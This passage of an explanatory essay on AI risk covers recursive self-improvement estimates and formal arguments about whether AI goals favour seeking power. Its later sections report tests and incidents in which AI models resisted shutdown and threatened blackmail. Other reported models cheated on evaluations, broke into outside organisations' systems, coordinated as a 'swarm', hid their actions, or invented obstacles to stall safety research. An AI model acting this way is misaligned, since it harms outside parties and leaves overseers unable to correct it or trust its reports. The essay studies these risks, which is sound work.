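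The toy model also leaves out money. AI companies keep adding chips and staff, which can sustain rapid progress even when the loop would fade without them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but the compute was still growing.

Another approach is to estimate how much faster research labour has to become to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about 5 times, and attributes to Anthropic an estimate nearer 40 times. Suppose that doubling AI's capability doubles the speed of research labour, and that each further doubling is 15 per cent harder, as it was for chips. On Redwood's estimate, each doubling would speed up progress by 35 per cent, easily offsetting the added difficulty, and r would be about 1.2. On Anthropic's, each doubling would speed up progress by 14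 per cent, and r would be just under 1. Chips may be a bad guide to AI, and both estimates are rough, but reasonable people can evidently put r above or below 1.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Mowshowitz concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with little or no human help, less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that faster progress on well-specified tasks carries over to the rest of research, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own staff's real work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

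People still do the parts of the work that AI does badly, and their speed limits the overall pace. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". If AI took over those parts too, human speed would no longer limit the loop, and r could rise well above what the 2026 data would suggest.

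## Whether most goals give a machine reason to seek power

A machine far more capable than people would endanger them only if it used that advantage against them. Many specialists expect even a machine indifferent to people to come into conflict with them, because power helps with almost any goal and people now hold most of it. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to make this argument precise and have proved parts of it.

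### The proposed convergent goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro warned that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. He gave the example of a robot built to play chess. Unless its designers took special care, it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because these actions would help it play more and better chess. He called such tendencies drives and expected them in advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

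In his thesis of instrumental convergence, Bostrom inferred more generally that many intelligent agents will probably pursue whatever helps with a wide range of goals. He discussed survival, stable goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, and found exceptions to each.

Survival is useful to most machines, as it is to Russell's coffee robot, because a machine that has been switched off can't pursue its goal. But the goal may not depend on any particular machine surviving. If a program can copy itself, little is lost when one copy is deleted, because the others can pursue the same goal. Bostrom therefore considered stable goals more fundamental than survival for software.

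In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists an attempt to make it play checkers because it judges the change by its present goal, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser does. Bostrom thought an agent might still have good reasons to change its goals. It might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trade with it. It might delete part of a goal that took up memory and would almost never affect a decision. People sometimes knowingly change their own values, for instance by deciding to have a child they expect to love but do not love yet.

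In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Once an agent has dropped a goal, it no longer fails by its own standards if it does nothing to achieve it. However, the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to drop it, so it would often have a reason to keep it.

Greater intelligence helps an agent make better decisions, but gaining it takes time and effort, and an agent with good advisers may not need it. Bostrom mentioned the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He expected a machine to value self-improvement most when it had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence and its goals were large enough for that position to be useful.

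Resources are more useful to an agent with the technology to turn them into whatever it wants. A superintelligence could settle much of the observable universe by launching a single self-copying spacecraft. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the extra matter to build defences for the planet and computers to plan its affairs. But Bostrom limited this argument mainly to a superintelligence without serious rivals. An agent that had similarly powerful competitors, or lacked the technology to expand easily, might find that more resources were not worth what it would take to get them.

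### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's statement moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. Thorstad divides the argument into three claims of increasing strength:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

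Thorstad illustrates the difference with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money, a few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. He adds that people don't try to take over the world partly because they would fail, but also because most of them find the idea unappealing.

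An indifferent machine would lack the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, so his example mainly shows that somebody first has to establish that the machine would be indifferent. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives an example that doesn't depend on scruples. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the money is worth less to him than the time it would take, and he might fail. An agent has to weigh the benefits of power against the drawbacks of pursuing it.

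Even the claim that power would help a machine depends on what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of this, and doubts that the accounts philosophers have offered lead to anything dangerous.

All this matters for the best-known detailed case for alarm, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith set out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

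| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI agents that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build agents that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the agents in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
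| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He called the figures highly unstable and hoped mainly to make the disagreements clearer.

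Instrumental convergence supports both the premise that safe agents are much harder to build and the premise that some agents will seek power and do great damage. If power helps with most goals, it is hard to find a useful goal that it doesn't help with. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's other figures but cut the chance of damaging power-seeking from 65 to 10 per cent would get an overall probability of less than 1 per cent.

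Carlsmith emphasised power because an agent seeking it would try to defeat people's efforts to clean up after something went wrong, and might be better at planning than they were. An aeroplane crash or a reactor meltdown can also do terrible damage, but people can clean up after it without an opponent trying to stop them.

### A three-in-four chance of staying on

Some researchers have tried to replace examples with proofs. Suppose a machine can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about any one of three others. Nobody knows what it wants, so the utility of each outcome, a number that measures how much the machine wants it, is chosen at random without favouring any of the four. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the one it wants most. Three of the four require it to stay on, so it will prefer to stay on with probability 3/4.

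The machine's preference comes entirely from the number of outcomes available if it stays on compared with the number if it is shut down. With nine outcomes available to a machine that stays on, the probability that it prefers to stay on would be 90 per cent, and with ninety-nine it would be 99 per cent.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved results of this kind for a large class of environments. They counted rearrangements of values to avoid assuming any particular probabilities. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 to the machine, in some order. There are 24 ways to assign these values. In six of them shutdown is worth 10, and in the other 18 the machine does best to stay on. "Most" goals favour staying on in the sense that, for any four values with a single highest, three-quarters of the rearrangements favour it.

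By the same count, the machine probably won't end up in any other single outcome. A robot that tends not to stay forever in one corner of a room may still pass through that corner. Shutdown differs because the machine cannot leave it, so a machine whose goal is any other outcome has to avoid shutdown completely. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If turning left means that a ghost kills the player at once, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's situations make it better not to turn left, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

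They also defined the power of a position mathematically as, roughly, the best result an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals. If the value of every outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because it leads to only one outcome, which is worth 1/2 on average. A position that offers a choice of two outcomes has a power of 2/3, and one that offers three has a power of 3/4.

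### What the theorem assumes

The proof applies to a simplified world called a finite Markov decision process. It has a limited number of possible states, and what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The agent always knows which state it is in, receives a reward for each state it visits, and follows the best possible policy for its rewards. The shutdown result also requires the agent to be patient, maximising its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cared only about the next moment would gain nothing from keeping its options open.

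The environment must also be structured so that the options on one side of a choice include a copy of the options on the other, as the three outcomes in the example include a copy of the single outcome of shutdown. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which the best route to most goals does not involve gaining power.

Real machines don't find perfect policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many imperfect ways of making decisions, provided that changing the agent's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. Suppose the machine in the example picks the better option 80 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. It will stay on with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 70 per cent, which is less than the 75 per cent for a machine that always picks the better option but still more often than not.

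Neither version proves that machines would take power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally if, when or why power-seeking disempowers others. Thorstad stresses this gap. A machine may resist being switched off without planning to take over the world, although a machine with such a plan would certainly resist.

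Thorstad also uses the counting argument's own reasoning against it, in an imagined case called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single state of being off with a large network of harmless states, where the machine counts sheep in a slightly different way in each. It can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland has 100 states and the outside world still offers three outcomes, a machine with random goals will enter Dreamland with probability 100/103, or about 97 per cent. Anyone who trusts the count should conclude that designers can make machines safe by adding enough of these harmless states.

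A natural reply is that a sensible machine would treat different kinds of sheep-counting as nearly the same. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but thinks it gives up the counting argument by admitting that the number of states doesn't determine what a machine will pursue. He is right that the probability depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. But people mostly build machines to achieve things outside the machine, such as curing diseases or earning money. For goals like these, all of Dreamland is about as useless as being off, while many outcomes in the outside world differ in how well they achieve the goal.

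### Random desires and their biases

Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have randomly chosen desires, and asked what it would then tend to do. He represented these desires by assigning a number to every complete way the world might turn out. Each number is chosen at random, independently of the others. They all have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above it as the same amount below it.

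He proved that in a single choice between two actions, however complicated, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. The probability of 3/4 describes a different situation, in which the machine can choose among the three outcomes after staying on. If it had to stay on without controlling which outcome followed, it would compare shutdown with the average of the three and be equally likely to prefer either. The rise from 1/2 to 3/4 comes entirely from the later choice, so the example supports a tendency to keep control more than a tendency to stay on.

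Gallow found three biases:

- **Predictable results.** An action with many possible results has an expected value close to the average, because good and bad results partly cancel out. A more predictable action is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. In his illustration with three actions, the probabilities of choosing them are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
- **Keeping desires.** Suppose a machine can keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. There are three possible futures, and it keeps its desires in two of them. If each is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it will keep its desires with probability 2/3.
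- **Later choices.** Suppose the machine sees ten prizes, one a day, and must either take each day's prize or wait for the next. It will wait on the first day with probability 9/10, because nine of the ten prizes come later.

A bias towards options that lead to more choices later can make an agent take risks. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. All else equal, an agent with random desires that makes a plan and sticks to it will probably play, because playing can lead to many more choices. The bias also doesn't clearly favour getting rid of people. Other agents keep forcing us to make new decisions, so a world without them might offer fewer choices.

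None of the three biases implies that a machine is likely to attack anyone. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either. The biases can also conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that an action that opens up many later choices may be less predictable, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a reader's example.

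Gallow also said that critics should focus on how he spreads probabilities over desires, and there is a good objection to it. If the desirability of each complete future is set independently, a machine may find a world with a million paperclips wonderful and one with a million and one terrible. Hardly anyone would build a machine with such desires. Real goals have patterns, and a machine that wants paperclips will usually want more of them. Steel and energy are useful for that goal and for many others that people might give a machine. His method therefore probably understates how often resources would help, although it is still a fair test of how much we can predict from instrumental rationality alone.

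Suppose that the four utilities in the small example are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that resisting shutdown reduces the machine's utility by c, whatever happens afterwards. The probability that it still prefers to resist is 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. This is 75 per cent when c is 0, 65 per cent when c is 0.1, about 50 per cent when c is 0.25, and 27 per cent when c is 0.5.

### Where power predicts behaviour

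Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to find what was right in the original claim without relying on rewards that add up over time. His agent makes a series of choices, some followed by chance events, to maximise expected utility, and cares only about the final outcome. Its utilities are random, with probabilities that stay the same if the outcomes are swapped around. Any pattern of preferences is possible except indifference between all outcomes.

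Tarsney says an agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities of different outcomes. He defines "wider" in four ways and proves how a random agent would choose under each definition.

| How the stronger position compares with the weaker one | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It allows everything the weaker one does, and more | Is more likely to choose the stronger position |
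| It extends what the weaker one allows in every direction | Almost certainly chooses the stronger position |
| It allows everything the weaker one does, and more, once we swap some outcomes for others | Is at least as likely to choose the stronger position |
| It extends what the weaker one allows in every direction, once we swap some outcomes for others | Is more likely to choose the stronger position |

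These results cover several items on Bostrom's list. A surviving agent can usually do nothing and get much the same result as if it had been destroyed, but it can also do other things. Free information also widens an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, proved the related theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent of this kind. Money and energy would count as power if they helped with every goal, though Tarsney notes that this is quite an idealisation.

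If a more powerful position is better for every goal the agent might have, the agent will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and gets one of the other three at random. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others has a probability of 1/6. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid the disaster, because in the second it would have only a 5/6 chance of avoiding it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead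 of 1/3. No ranking of the two positions by power would predict both choices, so we would have to know something about the agents' goals.

The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position is better for any goal. Nobody could have such power in practice, but near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It would be much less useful for predicting what agents will do in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals have rivals, and seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

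Whether a machine has reason to seize power depends partly on how far it surpasses people. Suppose a machine values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and peaceful cooperation at u. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than u. A machine that values cooperation at 0.9 needs a chance of more than 90 per cent. If rivals, institutions and a lack of physical resources keep that chance at 5 per cent, only a machine that values cooperation at less than 0.05 will try. But if an intelligence explosion puts one machine so far ahead that it is almost certain to succeed, it may try even if it values cooperation highly.

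Even among people who accept Bostrom's view of goals, known as instrumental convergence, those who expect machines to stay roughly level with human institutions have less reason to fear that machines will seek power than those who expect one system to pull far ahead.

Even great power need not leave anyone else worse off. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but are so deferential that any one of them could get different toppings just by asking. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without taking anything from the others. Agents compete for power when they want incompatible things and won't give way, as people and an indifferent machine might over land or energy.

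### Random goals and trained goals

All these results start from ignorance about what a machine wants, but companies don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and Gallow suggests that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any other particular thing.

Thorstad illustrates the point with his own values. He assigns 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder are included, most rearrangements of his values would make him some kind of criminal. But this doesn't show that he could easily have become one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Similarly, training may reliably produce a machine that doesn't resist shutdown, even if most rearrangements of its values would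 favour resisting.

Tarsney leaves open whether training is reliable enough. He remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Designers would need to make that probability far lower than it would be if the machine's goals were random, and to do so before they could see how the machine behaves when it has a real chance of gaining power.

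Training may also encourage power-seeking. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that, for most rewards, trained systems will tend to seek power only to the extent that they actually optimise the reward used in training. But companies want systems that complete long and difficult tasks, and a system that secures more computing time, keeps its access to files and avoids interruption will often complete more of them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that because seeking power often leads to useful results, training can reward it without anyone intending it to. Penalising such behaviour whenever people notice it could teach a system to seek power discreetly, or only when nobody is watching closely.

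A trained system could therefore be much less inclined to seek power than one with random goals, or more inclined. Calculations about random goals cannot show which, because they leave out the training. Gallow concludes that people need to investigate what desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

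## What AI systems have done when rules or people stood in the way of a task

Since 2025, researchers have studied how trained AI systems behave when a rule or a person stands in the way of a task. In 2026, several systems broke into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. These cases are the best evidence so far on whether machines do harm without malice.

The same act can have several causes. A system may pursue an assigned task too hard. Training may have taught it to aim at passing tests, regardless of what the tests were meant to measure. It may be playing a role that the situation suggests. Or it may have a lasting goal of its own that it pursues in every task. A lasting goal would be the most dangerous cause, because giving the system a better task would not remove it.

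### Blackmail and shutdown tests

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email agents in fictional companies. Each had a harmless business goal and could send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die.

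Anthropic's researchers concluded that models from every major developer would sometimes deliberately choose harm when that was the way to avoid replacement or achieve a goal, but said they knew of no such case in real use. They admitted that the setting was artificial because the emails put the threat and the secret side by side and left the model few options besides failing or causing harm.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a plainer test in 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100. Shutting down would only have left a few problems unsolved, so o3's behaviour looks more like an attempt to finish the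 task, as with Russell's coffee robot, than an attempt to survive.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the model resisted because it had received conflicting orders to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they told it that accepting the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped resisting. Ambiguity explains much of the behaviour, but Palisade later found that other models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered even after a clear instruction.

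### The role-play objection

Language models are trained to continue a text in a fitting way, and their training data includes many stories in which a threatened computer fights back. An email agent that discovers an affair on the afternoon of its shutdown is in a situation like those stories. Critics say that the model is only continuing the story, and that its threats reveal no goal of its own. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared this kind of research to attempts half a century earlier to teach apes language. They argued that researchers in both fields had relied on striking anecdotes, used too few control conditions and read human motives into what they saw.

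Anthropic conceded part of this in 2025, when it ran similar scenarios on OpenAI's models and wrote that designing the scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". A team that adjusts a scenario until models misbehave shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in an ordinary office.

In one of Anthropic's own checks, Claude Opus 4 first had to say whether it was in a test or in a real company. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it called the situation real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it called it a test. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, because we might expect the opposite if the model had been playing a part in a story. But the model could also have called the situation real as part of playing that role.

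The philosophical case for explaining this behavior as role-play comes largely from Murray Shanahan and two colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2023. They also saw that the explanation offers little comfort, because a model that plays a threatened character and has an email account sends real threats. If the behavior is role-play, the remedy would be different, perhaps training on different stories, but the recipient would be no better off.

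Developers have since trained much of this behaviour out of their models, at least in the scenarios that revealed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, though it often remarked that it was probably in a test. OpenAI worked with the evaluator Apollo Research to reduce "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Training cut the rate for o3 from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. These improvements are hard to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

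### Cheating on tests

More recent evidence mostly concerns less dramatic misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the score is supposed to measure, for example by changing the test that a program has to pass. On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a measure of this. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

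Gray Swan traces the cheating to training, where a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company's view that the target rate should be "very close to 0%", because agents have many chances to cheat each day. An agent that cheats independently in 0.8 per cent of cases has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred cases. The scenarios are designed to tempt models, though, so an agent doing routine work may have far fewer opportunities to cheat.

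AISI looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without going outside set limits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. The counts are minimums, because the automated monitor could miss cases. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some had considered the rules beforehand and gone ahead anyway. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

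In one case, AISI had set up a test wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage and obtained no information. AISI thinks it could have succeeded against weaker defences.

AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. Gray Swan's results are consistent with this. The model that cheated most did so 78 times as often as the one that cheated least, and some of the most capable models were among those that cheated least. Developers can evidently do a lot to reduce cheating. But AISI also warns that more capable models may do more damage when they cheat and hide it better, so the risk could grow even if the rate of cheating didn't.

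An aim of getting a good score is enough to explain all of this behavior. The behavior supports the claim that training can produce an aim its makers did not choose, but it is much weaker evidence that such an aim would lead to a catastrophe, since most of the cheating only makes a measurement inaccurate.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The same behavior had serious consequences outside the laboratory in July 2026, when several models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the models on ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking problems, and had relaxed some safeguards to see their full ability. The models were supposed to work without internet access, but they reached the internet.

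According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

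OpenAI (2026) first described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and its fuller account in August supports this description. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve a problem looked for the answer elsewhere.

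Most of them had already got the right answer by cheating. Many continued to attack Hugging Face for days because they had read about the test online and believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra effort could not improve their scores.

This behavior fits a tendency to seek passing results better than it fits excessive devotion to the assigned task. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could break into particular programs, and a stolen answer would not have shown whether they could. Its investigators also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training reinforced it.

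OpenAI identified three other causes. The agents rarely gave up on problems that looked impossible, they communicated without permission by leaving notes in a shared internal service, and they adopted one another's goals. Some stopped working on their own problems to gather access and credentials that might help the group, which they called a "swarm". One agent recognised that it should not attack a real company and paused, but another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

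The way the agents gathered access is the closest real example so far of what the theory of convergent goals predicts, since access was useful whichever problem an agent had to solve. The agents had a narrow aim, and nobody had told them to seek power. But they coordinated poorly, obstructing one another's work and ignoring requests to pause. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that they also tried to hide what they had done, which an agent might do simply because detection would end its attempt.

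Security specialist McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, describes the Hugging Face breach as more about containment than about an attacker, and thinks familiar security practices still decide the outcome. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* points out that neither OpenAI's models nor Anthropic's would have hacked anyone without prompting, and suggests that such disclosures may be partly marketing.

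They are right that the agents' skill at hacking is not a sign of bad intentions, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack. However, OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. Better containment would have prevented the damage, but the agents would still have tried to do the same thing.

### Four incidents with Claude models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and announced on July 30 that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems in three of them. It later found a fourth case, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as severe. In each case, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company in a hacking exercise. The model was told it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had connected it.

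The models behaved differently once they were online:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that were checking new packages, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that the exercise included it, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
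- An internal research model attacked an unrelated organisation, then recognised it as real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after its target had gone offline. It had tried to abandon the task as soon as it noticed, and tried seven more times later.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew that judgment. It now blamed recklessness (a willingness to risk harm to finish a task) and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue). It found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four cases, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

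The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic gave fresh copies of the model the material that the original had received during the incident, piece by piece. The copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the original model's output had clearly identified the material as real in about 1 per cent of its steps.

Anthropic's researchers then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When the model saw stronger signs that the situation was real just before committing to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent. It still went ahead about 45 per cent of the time, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in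 22 per cent of replays.

When a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing the model had read, it stopped in 90 per cent of replays. Once it had taken three more steps after the reminder, the figure fell to 40 per cent. This looks more like a tendency to continue work already under way than a settled wish to do harm. The research model's behaviour also suggests this. When Anthropic gave it a legitimate way to end a broken exercise without penalty, it used it in every replay within four steps of discovering that its target had gone. Its decision to stop attacking a real company was less reassuring, because only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point ended the same way within ten steps.

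Although Mythos 5 did not hide what it did, it may not have been fully candid about what it thought. When asked ordinary questions, it admitted in 13 per cent of its answers that it might be causing real harm. That figure rose to 27 per cent when researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read. Tools that try to interpret the model's internal activity also found possible signs of doubts it had not written down, though Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

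The incidents also bear on the role-play objection. Mythos 5 said that it was taking part in an exercise, and treated a real library, real companies and a real database as part of it. Believing that nothing is real may be a milder failing than not caring about people, but the effect on the database's owners was the same. A misconfigured test also cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate one, reported by AISI, in which the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions there.

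Anthropic could not find a single cause in the model's training, but it identified one mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises that rewarded the model only for accepting that it could not finish the task. Anthropic released the version without these exercises, partly because staff found it much more usable, and now thinks that leaving them out probably made the model worse. Commercial pressure for persistent agents can therefore make models reckless even when nobody wants that.

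Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs. A habit of cheating learned on artificial tests can apparently spread to attacks on outsiders.

### Whether newer models behave better

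Both companies say their newer models are less reckless. Anthropic recreated its worst incident in simulation, using an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. It separately measured how often models tried to leave a closed test environment. OpenAI modelled a test on the Hugging Face case to see whether a model facing a hard or impossible problem would go beyond its authorised target. AISI ran its own simulations of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, as Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports.

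| Behaviour in simulation | Earlier model | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos 5: 82% | Claude Opus 5: 31%; Claude Mythos 5.1: 33% |
| Attempt to leave the test environment (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos 5: 59% | Claude Opus 5: 15%; Claude Mythos 5.1: 0% |
| Going beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
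| Completed attack on an outside party (AISI) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |

The last two rows compare the same two models and rank them in opposite orders. Astra looked perfect in its maker's test but much worse than its predecessor in AISI's. Astra's rate in AISI's simulations fell substantially when researchers told it that anything they had not listed was out of bounds. A single behaviour score can therefore be very misleading, because it depends on the details of the situation and the instructions.

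Models' growing ability to recognise tests makes the results even harder to use. Astra remarked much more often than Sol that it was being tested, and Transformer reports that Apollo Research thought this made its tests of Astra far less informative. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, showed even more signs of recognising tests. It behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

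Models can behave better or worse when they suspect they are being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less when it thought its situation was a test. In Anthropic's recreation of an incident, newer Claude models did severe harm only when they said their surroundings were fake. They were right, and Anthropic is unsure how they would act in a real case. Simulations may therefore overstate the danger for one model and understate it for another.

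### A model that quietly did less

In a different kind of case, a model failed to do what people asked, and a conscience or something like one seems to have been involved. From August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they used it for safety research. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researchers switched to another model.

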